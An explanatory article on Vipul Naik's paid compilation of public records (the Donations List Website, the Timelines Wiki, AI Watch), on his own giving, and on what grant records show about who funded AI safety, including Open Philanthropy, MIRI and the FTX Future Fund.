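# Vipul Naik's Donations List Website and the timelines that track AI safety and its funding

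## Who is Vipul Naik, and how does he pay for public records?

Vipul Naik (born 1986) is an Indian-born mathematician and data scientist. Since 2015 he has paid people, mostly out of his own pocket, to compile public records about philanthropy, technology and AI safety. He built the Donations List Website, a database of who gave how much to whom, with Issa Rice, a programmer and writer who has worked for him for most of that time. Rice also hosts the Timelines Wiki, a collection of chronologies, and runs AI Watch, a database of people and organizations in AI safety. People who use these sites to learn who funded AI safety are relying on work that Naik commissioned, largely from a few freelancers at modest rates.

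Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to use evidence and argument to work out which uses of money and working time do the most good, and then to act on the answer. They sort their giving by cause area, the field a donor hopes to help, such as global health, farm animals or AI safety. AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm, whether because people misuse it or because a capable system pursues aims nobody wanted. Alignment is research on giving AI systems the aims their makers intend. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit founded in 2000, worked mainly on alignment for most of its history. In 2024 MIRI announced that alignment research was "extremely unlikely to succeed in time" to prevent a catastrophe, and it turned mostly to policy.

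Open Philanthropy is the largest philanthropic funder in these records. It was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, and earlier records use the old name. It grew out of a partnership between GiveWell, which evaluates charities and recommends a short list of them, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune has paid for most of its grants. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

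### From olympiads to data science

Naik says he went to school in Noida, outside Delhi, and won silver medals for India at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2003 and 2004. He earned an undergraduate degree in mathematics and computer science at the Chennai Mathematical Institute, moved to the University of Chicago in 2007 and received his doctorate there in December 2013. He also started wikis on single subjects, including Groupprops, which covers group theory, the branch of algebra that deals with symmetry. He calls Groupprops "my brainchild" in *User:Vipul* and has been its main contributor.

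Around the end of 2013 he and Jonah Sinick started Cognito Mentoring, an advising service for students. They did not expect it to earn money at first, so Naik drew on long-term savings and asked his parents for a financial cushion. After that he went into data science. His biography page still lists him as a data scientist and software engineer at The Arena Group, a media and technology company, but this is out of date. In September 2022 he called it "the job I'm leaving" in *Donation history*, a year-by-year account of his gifts. By March 2023 he had switched from full-time to part-time work, partly to free time for "activities of direct social value". He does not name the part-time employer in that account.

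### How the contract work runs

Naik uses "contract work" to mean research, writing, programming and data entry that he directs and pays individuals to do. It began in April 2015 with an "Experimental Content Creation Grant" to one writer, Alex K. Chen, part of which paid Chen to write Wikipedia articles. According to Naik's *Sponsored Wikipedia editing*, Chen would get $1 for every 1,000 views of pages he had created before 2015 and $1 for every 500 views of pages he created in 2015. Naik would add a one-time payment, normally $25, for each page that he had requested or approved and that met his standard.

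The formula did not get Naik the pages he wanted. Chen tended to write about what interested him, and though his articles were often too short to earn the one-time payment, he still got paid for their page views. So Naik began to shift from paying for page views to paying for work he had chosen, and drew up a shorter list of pages with higher prices and deadlines. He offered $60 for a timeline of the taxi company Uber, extended the deadline twice, cut the price each time, and eventually paid $35. For 2016 he halved the rate on the oldest pages and replaced separate deadlines with a running quota that required Chen, on any Sunday, to have finished about one article from the list for each week of the year so far.

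Naik had more trouble finding workers than designing their pay. In *Looking for Wikipedia article writers*, Naik (2016) advertised on the EA Forum for people to write timelines of malaria, cholera and influenza, arguing that donors needed a "bird's eye view" of global health. Naik's friend Sebastian Sanchez saw the post and signed on. That summer a friend of Rice's recruited a group of high school students, but none of them continued past the summer. A second post in December brought in no new writers. The Wikipedia work stopped in March 2017 after a dispute with other Wikipedia editors, and some of it moved to the Timelines Wiki. By the end of 2021 the main active workers were Rice and Sanchez.

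Naik publishes what he pays for each job. Each worker has a file on GitHub, a site for sharing code and data. Rice's file includes finished and half-finished tasks whose pay hasn't been set. Once Naik has settled the pay, the task goes into Vipul Naik's contract work portal, which is public, with the worker's name, the completion date, the payer, the amount, the topic and usually a note on how he arrived at the sum. The notes also cover failed jobs. When Rice left a review of GiveWell unfinished in 2016, the two agreed on $100 instead of the intended $300. A writer received $5 even though he discovered that the Wikipedia article he was about to create already existed.

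How Naik pays depends on the job. Sanchez earned $9 an hour for data entry on Org Watch, which extends AI Watch to organizations outside AI safety, and received $333 for 37 hours in March 2024. Rice charged $9.50 an hour in 2022 and $11.50 in 2023 and 2024, mostly for programming and for helping Sanchez. He logged his time in such detail that one entry is for a single minute, billed at 23 cents.

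Naik pays a fixed price for each timeline when it is completed. He paid Sanchez $170 for a timeline of Google Bard with 46 dated rows, $430 for one of large language models with 132 rows, and $710 for one of the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with 173 rows. Across the timelines of 2023 and early 2024, he paid roughly $2 to $4 a row. At Sanchez's hourly rate for data entry, that would cover 15 to 30 minutes to find an event, source it and write it up. The payment covers compiling what others have published and leaves little room for original investigation.

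Some of the money came from the Future Fund, a grantmaker that FTX financed. Its regranting program, which let chosen individuals give out its money, paid Sanchez more for several timelines than Naik would have. Sanchez received $1,200 for the timeline of existential risk, compared with the $600 Naik would have paid, and $1,500 rather than $750 for the timeline of nuclear risk. Naik himself paid for the timeline of the FTX collapse, but he still listed the program as the payer for work that Sanchez completed in December 2023, a year after FTX failed.

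The portal's page *Contract work (all tasks) for Vipul Naik* lists 947 tasks up to March 2024, worth $118,191.63. New timelines account for $51,848 of that, and updates to old ones for another $12,511. Data entry and coding, the main kinds of work databases need, account for about $11,000 each.

These figures leave out stipends, which are payments not tied to a task and made up most of Rice's earnings. Between 2015 and June 2025 he earned $79,996 through the portal, including $45,787 in stipends from Naik and $31,151 for Naik's tasks. The rest came from small commissions and royalties and from jobs for other clients, including $645 from Peter Hurford and $594 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports AI safety researchers. Rice's earnings peaked in 2017 and had fallen below $1,400 a year by 2021. His task payments include $4,333 for the Donations List Website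 and only $500 for AI Watch, but the stipends aren't labeled by project, so these sums don't show what either project cost.

At the start of 2018, Naik put his total spending on contract work at about $75,000. In *Contract work*, he later put it at about $175,000 as of December 2021. The portal allows a rough check of both totals. Up to the end of 2017, task payments to all workers plus Rice's stipends come to about $69,000, which leaves a plausible $6,000 for Chen's page views and other extras. Up to the end of 2021, the same two items come to about $142,500. The remaining $32,500 would have to be stipends to other workers, page-view payments and commissions, which is possible, but the gap is larger than the earlier one. Another $20,300 in task payments followed by March 2024, part of it the Future Fund's money.

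### What he has given away

Naik's own donations are smaller than his contract payments, and he has explained nearly all of them in writing. He began in 2007 and 2008 with gifts of $10 to $100 to organizations such as the Wikimedia Foundation and Mozilla, which he considered a fair one-time price for services he would use for life. In July 2008 he began sponsoring children through Children International after a fundraiser stopped him on a Chicago street, and by early 2010 he was sponsoring 15 of them at $330 a month. He later attributed the decision to "some poor thinking and prioritization".

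He probably changed his mind because of a video conversation between the philosopher Peter Singer and the economist William Easterly. He watched it in December 2009 and thinks it was where he first heard of GiveWell. Two months later he ended the sponsorships. In 2010 he gave $8,350 in three installments to VillageReach, a health charity that was then GiveWell's top recommendation, and $7,500 toward a researcher's study of low-cost private schools in developing countries. His gifts that year totaled $16,510, about 40% of all the donations he has listed.

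He could not keep that up. In 2011 he gave only $520, to the Seasteading Institute, which promotes self-governing communities at sea, mainly to compensate its staff for the time they had spent on his questions. In 2012 he gave $500 to GiveDirectly, which gives cash to poor households. GiveWell hoped donors would split their money among its top three charities in the ratio 7:2:1, with GiveDirectly second. Naik expected GiveDirectly to fall short of its share because its approach was newer, and he later said that it had.

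He donated nothing in 2013, while Cognito Mentoring was using up his savings, and nothing from 2014 through 2017, because he had come to think it was better to save than to donate right away. The contract work grew during these years, so he was still spending money on causes he cared about.

On December 22, 2018, Naik donated $3,000. He gave $2,000 to GiveWell to pass on to its top charities and put $500 into a donor lottery on Rice's behalf. Entrants in a donor lottery pool their money, and a draw picks one of them to decide where the whole pool goes, with chances in proportion to what each put in. The pool was $500,000, so Rice had a one in a thousand chance of directing it. The last $500 went to MIRI, also on Rice's behalf, and is the only gift on Naik's list to an organization devoted to AI safety.

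In March 2019, after a long written analysis, Naik gave £3,200 ($4,306) to the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool, England, that lodged people cheaply or for free while they worked on effective altruist projects. That December he sent $3,000 to the Free Migration Project, a nonprofit whose board he sat on, counting it as $500 for each of his six years there. He did not donate in 2020 because housemates had fallen behind on rent in the pandemic, he wanted cash on hand to exercise stock options, and he had no time to study charities properly. From July 2021 he set aside $1,000 a month for giving, and in October he sent $1,000 of it to a blogger who writes about Korean television dramas.

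He gave another $3,000 to the Free Migration Project in January 2022. In September he decided to stop donating for the year, partly because the Future Fund had brought so much new money into the fields he might support that it seemed better to save his for his own projects. A month later he changed his mind and announced $5,000 for the Animal Welfare Fund, which makes grants to animal charities. After FTX collapsed, he was unsure whether to change his plan and asked on the EA Forum in early December. He got no answers and made the gift on December 16 as planned.

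That is the last donation on his list. When he went part-time in March 2023, he stopped adding to the fund, which still held $11,000 of the $20,000 he had set aside. The gifts total about $41,500.

### Whether paid work is a donation

The sum would be several times larger if Naik counted payments for contract work as donations, as Peter Hurford, a co-founder of the research group Rethink Priorities, does in his public list. Some of Hurford's entries labeled "Rethink Priorities" are for work he commissioned. Naik excludes such payments because they are "in exchange for work that I directly control", and he adds that tax authorities generally agree with him when they decide what is deductible.

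The appeal to tax law is the weaker of his two reasons, because his own list includes $1,000 to an individual blogger, which would not normally be deductible either. Control is a better test, though a few of his gifts come close to failing it. The $7,500 he gave in 2010 went to one particular study after long correspondence about it, and the $520 for the Seasteading Institute was nearly a fee, but somebody else ran the work in both cases. Hurford's way of counting also has some merit. The payer spends the money for the public's benefit and the product is free to all, and a foundation that commissions a report from a research group will often record the cost as a grant.

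The table compares Naik's donations with the payments for contract work listed on the portal. The Future Fund and other clients covered some of the task payments. The stipends are only Rice's, listed under the year he earned them.

| Year | Naik's gifts | Task payments, all workers | Stipends to Rice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $0 | $1,888 | $0 |
| 2016 | $0 | $17,911 | $13,050 |
| 2017 | $0 | $18,849 | $17,654 |
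| 2018 | $3,000 | $21,202 | $10,397 |
| 2019 | $7,306 | $15,557 | $1,792 |
| 2020 | $0 | $10,550 | $1,233 |
| 2021 | $1,005 | $11,939 | $449 |
| 2022 | $8,000 | $8,189 | $428 |
| 2023 | $0 | $10,416 | $432 |

Over these nine years, the contract work cost more than eight times what Naik donated. By his own rule he donated nothing in 2016 and 2017, though those would be among his most generous years if he counted contract work as Hurford does. Naik and Rice applied Naik's rule when they entered Hurford's donations in the Donations List Website. They left out the contract work, so Hurford's donations there add up to less than the total on Hurford's own list.

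## How do the databases record grants, people and organizations?

The Donations List Website stores donations in tables in a MySQL database, and its PHP pages display them as lists, totals and graphs. Naik publishes the code and all the data on GitHub, so anyone can download the database and query it. Rice compiled the first batch of donations and has kept adding more, while Naik takes "all responsibility for errors and inaccuracies".

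Each donation gets one row, with the donor, the donee (the recipient), the amount in US dollars, the date, the cause area, a link to the source and any notes. The row also has a field for an influencer, a person or organization that steered the donor toward the gift. In April 2024, for example, the site listed one donation to Ark, an education charity, of $350,000 from the Gates Foundation in 2017. According to the notes, the money was for Ark's general costs in its work on international education, and the grant ran from April 23, 2017 to April 29, 2018. The influencer field was empty. The software calculates the same statistics for every donee, even one with a single donation, so Ark's page gave the median, the mean and every tenth percentile of its donations, all $350,000.

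### Where the donations come from

Naik and Rice can learn about a gift from either the donor or the recipient. Large foundations often publish their grants in a form that a script can convert into rows. Gifts from individuals take more work, because while some donors keep a list, as Hurford does, others mention their gifts only in scattered posts, which someone has to find and enter by hand. Rice, who introduced the site in a 2019 EA Forum tutorial, had wondered what Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, and the pseudonymous writer Gwern had given away. He knew of no standard place to look this up until the Donations List Website covered them.

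Some charities list their donors publicly, but these lists can be hard to turn into database rows. MIRI's *Top Contributors*, for example, names only those of its 4,813 contributors who gave $5,000 or more and wished to be recognized. It gives a running total for each donor instead of separate gifts with dates. To work out when a donor gave and how much, someone would have to compare an older version of the list with a newer one and subtract.

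By 2019 the site covered the Gates, Ford, Hewlett and Arnold foundations, along with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy. The individual donors it listed came mostly from effective altruism and the overlapping rationality community, whose members try to improve how they reason and make decisions. Rice acknowledged that many other foundations and individuals were missing. Naik includes only gifts that someone has announced or given permission to share, so private donations don't appear, however large. If the site lists few gifts to an organization, its donors may simply not have made their gifts public.

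Even for the foundations it covers, the site may list only some of their grants. The Gates Foundation publishes some of its grants through the International Aid Transparency Initiative, which sets a common format for aid spending data. Rice found those easy to process, but the rest were difficult to process individually. Since the initiative deals with international aid, the missing grants probably include many made within the United States. The site's total for the Gates Foundation therefore shouldn't be treated as an estimate of all its giving.

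Ark's grant came from this source too. The link in its row leads to the initiative's general page for the Gates Foundation, so anyone who wants to check the $350,000 has to search for it there.

### One grant, several pages

In October 2017, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $3.75 million over three years to MIRI for general support. MIRI expected to spend most of it on salaries. The table compares what Open Philanthropy published about this grant with the row for Ark, to show what would go into each field.

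| Field | Ark's row in April 2024 | What Open Philanthropy published about the MIRI grant |
|---|---|---|
| Donor | Gates Foundation | Open Philanthropy |
| Donee | Ark | MIRI |
| Amount | $350,000 | $3,750,000 |
| Date | 2017 | October 2017 |
| Cause area | Education policy and administrative management | Potential risks from advanced AI |
| Influencer | Blank | Nick Beckstead, the grant investigator |
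| Notes | General support, April 2017 to April 2018 | General support over three years |

A visitor could find the grant on several pages. Open Philanthropy's donor page lists it with the funder's grants in every field, and a cause area filter can narrow the list to AI safety. In 2019 that page also had a table of Open Philanthropy's statements about ties between its staff and the groups it funded, from the years when it still published these disclosures. MIRI's donee page lists the grant with gifts from other donors. Donee pages have no cause area filter, because most recipients work in only one area. An organization that both gives and receives, such as the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, has a page for each role.

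Rice used Open Philanthropy and MIRI as his example of a donor-donee page, which lists every gift from one donor to one recipient, along with documents that mention both. The page puts the 2017 grant in context. Open Philanthropy had given MIRI $500,000 in 2016, and it later gave $2,652,500 in 2019 and $7,703,750 in 2020, plus $150,000 for a program to retrain people for AI safety work. Including the 2017 grant, these five grants total $14,756,250, about $1.17 million less than the $15,925,143 that MIRI credits to Open Philanthropy. Part of the gap may be matching funds, since MIRI includes in a donor's total any matching money that the donor's gifts brought in. Some grants could also be missing from the five. A database that used MIRI's figures would show a larger total than one that used Open Philanthropy's.

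Good Ventures has its own entry for the 2017 grant, with nearly the same wording as Open Philanthropy's. Someone who entered both as separate gifts would count the $3.75 million twice. Rice's list of foundations avoids this by treating Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy as one.

The site recorded all of Ark's grant under 2017, although the grant ran into 2018. If Naik and Rice treated the MIRI grant the same way, the whole $3.75 million would fall in 2017, and a graph by year would show a spike followed by a drop, even though MIRI had an average of $1.25 million a year to spend.

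A row also has little room for a funder's reasoning, so readers need the linked documents for that. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations" about its research. It later raised the amount to $3.75 million, largely because an outstanding machine learning researcher had given a very positive review of MIRI's work on logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. By then it had also made more grants in AI safety, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement. Its advisers' views as a whole still left it skeptical of the research, but a reader who saw only the two amounts might easily conclude that it no longer had doubts.

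The main page adds up donations from every donor. By default it shows only the top 30 donors, donees and cause areas, but visitors can choose to see the full list or only gifts by individuals. Showing individuals separately is useful because almost any individual's giving would be too small to notice next to the Gates Foundation's.

### Comparing claims of influence with recorded gifts

An influencer page lists the donations that a person or organization helped bring about. One of Rice's examples was Chloe Cockburn, who ran Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on criminal justice reform.

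GiveWell publishes estimates of its "money moved", the donations it says others made because of its advice. Naik and Rice entered these claims separately from the donations, which they took from donors or from recipients such as the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that provides mosquito nets. A table on the page then compared the money GiveWell claimed to have moved with the money accounted for in the database.

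Suppose GiveWell claimed to have moved $10 million to a charity in one year, and the database held $6 million in gifts to that charity with GiveWell listed as the influencer. The missing $4 million could be small gifts that nobody had published, public gifts that Naik and Rice hadn't entered yet, or an overestimate by GiveWell. A reader couldn't tell from the table which explanation was right, but could see how much of the claimed total came from named donations and where to look for the rest.

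The comparison would be more useful if it covered several advisers. In 2019 it existed only for GiveWell, even though Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities, also published figures for money moved. For Cockburn and the other advisers, the page could list donations but had no claim to check them against.

### The launch that kept moving

In his tutorial, Rice also asked readers whether they already used the site and what would make them use it more. They could reply in comments or fill in a form, anonymously if they wished. One reader replied that they had just used the site to trace their own funding to its original source.

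He acknowledged several faults in the site. He and Naik had labeled cause areas "in a somewhat ad hoc manner", so the same cause could appear under different names, and the hierarchy of causes was "a mess". Anyone who adds up AI safety grants by filtering for one label will therefore miss grants with another. They had written instructions for updating most donors and donees but had no regular schedule, so some records were more up to date than others. They had also entered only a fraction of the relevant documents.

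His most ambitious proposed addition was to record the considerations behind people's gifts, such as whether they preferred to give now or later and how much they trusted cost-effectiveness calculations. A donor could then look up where people with similar views had given. Recording these considerations would take far more judgment than copying an amount and a date, because most donors explain their choices in scattered posts or not at all.

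Rice and Naik had been developing the site since January 2017 and planned to launch it by the end of December 2019. In April 2024 Naik still described the data as preliminary and asked anyone who shared a link to say so. He expected to finish the "first round of development" by the end of July. In August 2026 the funding platform Manifund used his data in Trace, its own database of AI safety funding, and repeated at his request that the data "is preliminary and has not been completely vetted". Naik and Rice don't seem to have ever announced a formal launch, though the site has been public throughout.

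It is harder to tell how current the donations are. Manifund says it last updated its copy of Naik's data on August 24, 2026, but it gives the same date for the archived site of the defunct Future Fund, so this is probably when Manifund copied the data and not when Naik last added any. A machine-written summary puts the site's total at $72.8 billion for 1969 through 2023. That figure needs checking against the database before anyone quotes it, and even if correct, it depends heavily on which large foundations Naik and Rice included.

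### Tracking people instead of money

Rice began AI Watch on October 23, 2017 and started extending it into Org Watch on June 17, 2018. He modeled the design on Naik's websites and used the same tools, MySQL and PHP. AI Watch and Org Watch share their code and database. The code checks which web address a visitor used and shows the matching site.

Rice has no firm rules for whom to include. He explains on AI Watch that he generally looks for public work on AI safety that is new or that summarizes the subject in an original way. This can be a paper, book, blog post, flowchart or substantial comment. He also notices whose names keep coming up in discussions and on lists of workshop participants. He includes office managers and other general staff at safety organizations, although he isn't sure he should. He worries that a couple of blog posts may be too low a bar, but he prefers to include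 people and sort them with tags.

An organization qualifies for AI Watch if it states an interest in AI safety, or if someone with such an interest argues that its work is relevant. When an organization works on many global risks, or is trying to build highly capable AI, Rice tries to add only the people who work on safety. If he can't identify them, he adds everyone, so a count of people on AI Watch could include staff who do no safety work. He lists products, including websites and software tools, that he remembers seeing, as long as they are reasonably usable and polished. He calls the criteria for Org Watch "completely arbitrary".

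He leaves funders out of AI Watch because he hopes that the Donations List Website will cover them and that he can eventually connect the two. In practice, this excludes donors but not everyone who works for a grantmaker. For example, the shared database has files for Future Fund staff and for advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

Researchers can already use the two databases together. Rice once did this to check whether Open Philanthropy's money was reaching MIRI indirectly. He searched the donations data for organizations that had both received money from Open Philanthropy and given to MIRI, then used Org Watch to look for MIRI donors who worked at organizations Open Philanthropy funded. A match is only a lead, because an organization may have given MIRI money that came from someone else, and an employee who donates part of a salary isn't passing on a grant in any useful sense.

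### How a job becomes a record

The basic record in Rice's database is a position, meaning one person in one job at one organization. According to the instructions in the AI Watch repository, contributors should check team pages, LinkedIn, blog posts and Facebook. If an organization has removed or moved its team page, contributors can look for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a web archive. They then add the person's title, dates and sources to a text file, load it into the database and mark the task as ready for review. Rice has released the code and data into the public domain.

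MySQL accepts only complete dates, so a job that began in November 2022 gets the date November 1, 2022, with "month" in a second column to show how precise it is. The second column isn't always filled in. Three advisers to the Survival and Flourishing Fund have a start date of January 1, 2020 and no stated precision in a December 2025 copy of the repository made by uithub, a service that turns code into plain text. The source, an archived page from January 7, 2020, shows that they were advisers that week, and the start date is probably a placeholder.

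Blank end dates are a bigger problem for anyone counting current staff. Koen Holtman's row as founder of Holtman Systems Research has no end date, but a note shows that someone reviewed it on May 4, 2025, so he was probably still in the job then. G Gordon Worley III's row as research director of the Phenomenological AI Safety Research Institute also has no end date, but its archived source is from April 2019 and no later review is noted, so the row shows little about where he worked after 2019.

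The repository includes several searches for likely mistakes. One looks for people at the same organization with the same last name, which can catch a person entered as both "Alex Ray" and "Alexander Ray". Another finds people with two open positions at one organization. It would flag Andrew Critch, who is listed as part-time chief executive of the startup Encultured AI from December 2021 and as full-time chief executive from March 2022, with no end date for either. These searches can find inconsistencies between rows but can't detect people missing from the database.

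Rice thinks AI Watch covers the main AI safety organizations and that the gaps are mostly individual researchers, former employees and interns, along with many start and end dates. Part of his account is old. He says he has tables for people, organizations and positions and might add one for tools, but AI Watch now lists products. He may also have judged the coverage of the main organizations in that early period, when the field was much smaller.

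People can ask Naik to remove their information. He and Rice will generally agree if there is a good reason to keep it private and it is either hard to find elsewhere or already being removed from the other sites that show it. One good reason is a move into mental health work, where future clients shouldn't be able to look the person up. Naik and Rice would probably refuse someone whose old job is still on LinkedIn, however good the reason. They don't consider the policy binding and may change it without notice.

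They were still maintaining the database well after 2019. Some rows have review notes from August 2025. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source software, recorded an update to the repository on January 30, 2026, and listed 138 open issues, which contributors use to log errors, missing data and ideas for new features.

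## What do the grant records show about who funded AI safety?

A few wealthy people have supplied most of the recorded money for AI safety. Since about 2016, the largest share has come from the couple Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, mainly through Open Philanthropy. Their apparent share depends on which grants count as AI safety and which donors disclosed their giving.

### From Thiel to Open Philanthropy

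The *Timeline of AI safety*, a Timelines Wiki page with dated entries for grants, names PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel and Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn as key funders between 2000 and 2012. It has no entries for their gifts in those years, so the totals here come from other sources. MIRI credits the Thiel Foundation with $1,627,000 in all. Tallinn had given MIRI $604,500 by July 2018, according to a donations table in Rice's *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data*.

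According to the Timeline, 2015 was apparently the last year Thiel donated to AI safety. That money probably didn't go to MIRI, because in November 2021 MIRI still listed the Thiel Foundation among donors who had given it less than $500 since the start of 2015.

In 2015, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research grants to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. Open Philanthropy liked the institute's first selections and added $1.2 million. In 2016, Open Philanthropy made AI safety a priority and gave $5.6 million to the new Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley.

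Open Philanthropy's two largest early grants were $30 million to OpenAI in March 2017 and $55 million over five years, awarded in January 2019, to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. Together they make up more than half of the roughly $154 million in Open Philanthropy grants that the Timeline lists for 2015 through 2021.

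It is debatable whether the grants to OpenAI and CSET count as AI safety funding. The OpenAI grant was general support for an organization that was building advanced AI, and CSET also studies other technologies and security problems. Leaving these grants out would cut Open Philanthropy's recorded giving to the field by 55%.

### Cryptocurrency, small grants and the Future Fund

Cryptocurrency prices rose sharply in 2017, and people who had grown rich from them gave to MIRI. The Timeline doesn't break these gifts down by donor. Rice's table from July 2018 lists $631,137 from Jed McCaleb, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur, and $367,574 from Christian Calderon, but these are undated totals, so they don't show how much arrived in 2017. MIRI's later fundraisers raised less than the 2017 one, and MIRI suggested that 2017's unusual cryptocurrency prices were one reason. In May 2021 it announced two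 more cryptocurrency gifts, $15.6 million from an anonymous donor and $4.4 million from Vitalik Buterin.

Tallinn's giving grew with cryptocurrency too. In December 2017 he gave about $5 million to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative to pass on as grants. That grantmaking moved in 2019 to the new Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants for donors to make. In February 2020 he pledged that each year through 2024 he would give at least $2 million or the value of 20,000 ether (Ethereum's currency) at the year's lowest price, whichever was larger. At a lowest price of $1,000, for example, the minimum would be $20 million. As ether rose, his grants reached $15 million to $20 million in 2021, much of which went to AI safety.

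The Long-Term Future Fund pools donations from the public. In August 2018 its manager, Nick Beckstead, made his last round of grants, including $488,994 to MIRI. Beckstead had also investigated Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant to MIRI, so although the records list two funders, there was some overlap in who made the decisions.

A new team then began funding more individuals. In the last two rounds of 2019, every AI safety grant went to an individual, except those to AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers. The rounds were small, at $415,697 and $466,000 for all causes. The fund therefore widened the range of recipients more than it reduced the field's dependence on large donors.

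For a few months in 2022, the FTX Future Fund looked like a rival to Open Philanthropy. It launched in February with plans to give away at least $100 million that year, and by the end of June it estimated that it had made 76 grants in AI worth about $20 million. When FTX collapsed in November, the fund's staff resigned and warned that the fund would probably fail to honor many of its commitments. Open Philanthropy paused its grants for the long-term future while it reassessed, then invited the affected grantees to apply to it.

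Open Philanthropy's own spending on technical research soon fell. *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, by the pseudonymous writer 22tom (2024), sorted its grants by subject. Excluding evaluations, which test what AI models can do and how they behave, the total dropped from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023 and a projected $10.8 million in 2024. The writer classified most grants by name alone and expected some errors, but a few mislabeled grants could not explain a fall of more than 80%. The fall was partly due to a shift toward evaluations, which received 68% of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy had given to technical work in 2024 by October.

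### How much came from one funder?

The Timeline can't show how much of the field's funding came from each donor. Its editors tried to include most of Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants but set no such goal for other donors, so calculating shares from its entries would overstate Open Philanthropy's dominance.

MIRI's list of contributors gives a better total for calculating a funder's share, though only for one recipient. As of November 2021, named donors of at least $5,000 had given about $33.5 million in total, 44% of it from Open Philanthropy. By April 2026, the total was $39.8 million and Open Philanthropy's share was 40%. Buterin was the second-largest donor on both dates, with $5.4 million.

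The older list also helps date the $1.17 million gap between MIRI's figure for Open Philanthropy and the total of the funder's five known grants. In 2021 the two totals were within $2,000 of each other, so MIRI must have credited the extra money later.

Neither list includes the anonymous gift of $15.6 million. Adding it to the 2026 total lowers Open Philanthropy's share to 29%, and the anonymous donor's share is almost the same.

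The names on the list don't always identify the source of the money. Of the $7.7 million that MIRI received through Open Philanthropy in 2020, $1.46 million came from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Tallinn's money appears under three names: his own ($1.6 million), the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($3.4 million) and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative ($1.1 million). Together these amounts would exceed what Buterin gave, but they are an upper limit on Tallinn's giving, because McCaleb and others have also given through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

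On these figures, Open Philanthropy, the anonymous donor, Tallinn and Buterin together supplied up to 78% of the money from MIRI's larger donors, though none of them provided a majority alone.

### Counting the same dollar twice

Regranting makes totals for the whole field harder to calculate. If A gives B $100 and B gives C $40, a database correctly records two gifts totaling $140, but only $100 entered the field. Counting only A's gift avoids the error, as does counting what each recipient kept ($60 for B and $40 for C). Both methods require knowing that B's $40 came out of A's $100, which a list of gifts rarely shows.

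Rice ran into this problem when he combined donation and employment data to look for Open Philanthropy money reaching MIRI indirectly. He described the search in *Donations List Website tutorial and request for feedback* but didn't report a result.

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative shows how such a search could mislead. Open Philanthropy gave it about $400,000 in 2017 and another $955,000 in 2019. The initiative gave MIRI $600,000 in February 2019 and $300,000 in March 2020, so it fits the pattern Rice was looking for. However, Open Philanthropy's grants were for the initiative's core functions and its work with the Center for Human-Compatible AI. Tallinn had financed its grants program, so the money for MIRI more likely came from him.

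Some grants can't be traced to a particular donor. For example, Musk's $10 million and Open Philanthropy's $1.2 million went into the same pool at the Future of Life Institute. An analyst could assign 11% of every grant from that pool to Open Philanthropy, but that would only be an accounting rule.

### Who else used the data

The reader who replied to Rice's tutorial wanted to trace their own funding because they worked with people outside effective altruism and didn't want to seem to be hiding who paid for their work. They wrote that the information may have been available elsewhere, but the Donations List Website was the first source they found that let them trace the money fairly accurately.

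In 2023, GiveWiki, a site for donors who don't know the field well, ranked AI safety projects using records of past donations. Naik's database was one of its major sources. GiveWiki also imported grants from Open Philanthropy and other funds, and 36 donors supplied their own records. Evaluators then judged how the projects had turned out. GiveWiki explained that donors whose choices turned out well got higher scores, which gave them more influence over the ranking.

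GiveWiki combined the choices of 220 donors across 88 projects. The research group FAR AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center ranked highest, but the top scores were close, with 22 projects scoring between 186 and 213. More than 50 donors, who together had over $700,000 to give, wanted to follow the recommendations.

The method partly reused the judgments of large funders. GiveWiki acknowledged that grants from funds had heavily influenced its top three and that public records favored well-known organizations. It pointed readers who wanted something less orthodox to groups such as the Center on Long-Term Risk, whose score of 209 relied less on professional grantmakers. GiveWiki also lacked complete figures for what each project had received, so it couldn't tell donors which ones still needed money.

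Manifund calls Naik's site a "spiritual predecessor" of Trace, its funding database, and uses it as one of more than 20 sources. Manifund also draws on tax filings and recipients' disclosures, which can include gifts that the donor never announced. It uses AI to assign most of the cause labels, and its totals combine recorded grants with its own estimates for funders that don't report their donations.

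### What donation records leave out

Donation records leave out investments in AI companies, even when the investors are also donors. Tallinn led a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of FTX, led another investment, of $580 million, in April 2022. That was about 29 times what the Future Fund estimated it had granted for AI by the end of June. Investors expect a stake in return, and Anthropic could spend the money on building products as well as on safety research. Donation records also leave out what companies pay their own safety researchers.

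Government money is also largely missing from the records. In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for its Foundation Model Taskforce, which later became the UK AI Safety Institute. The taskforce also had economic goals, so anyone adding this sum would have to decide how much of it to count as AI safety funding.

The amounts also don't show whether a grant did any good. In *Regranting in 2026*, Manifund presents the research group Timaeus as a success story. Four regrantors gave it $143,000 to get started in August 2023. It later merged with Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). This is good evidence that the regrantors spotted a group that a much larger funder would want to back, but it doesn't show that the work made AI safer. Manifund also had a reason to choose a flattering example, since it was raising money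 for the regranting program.

### Funding in 2025 and 2026

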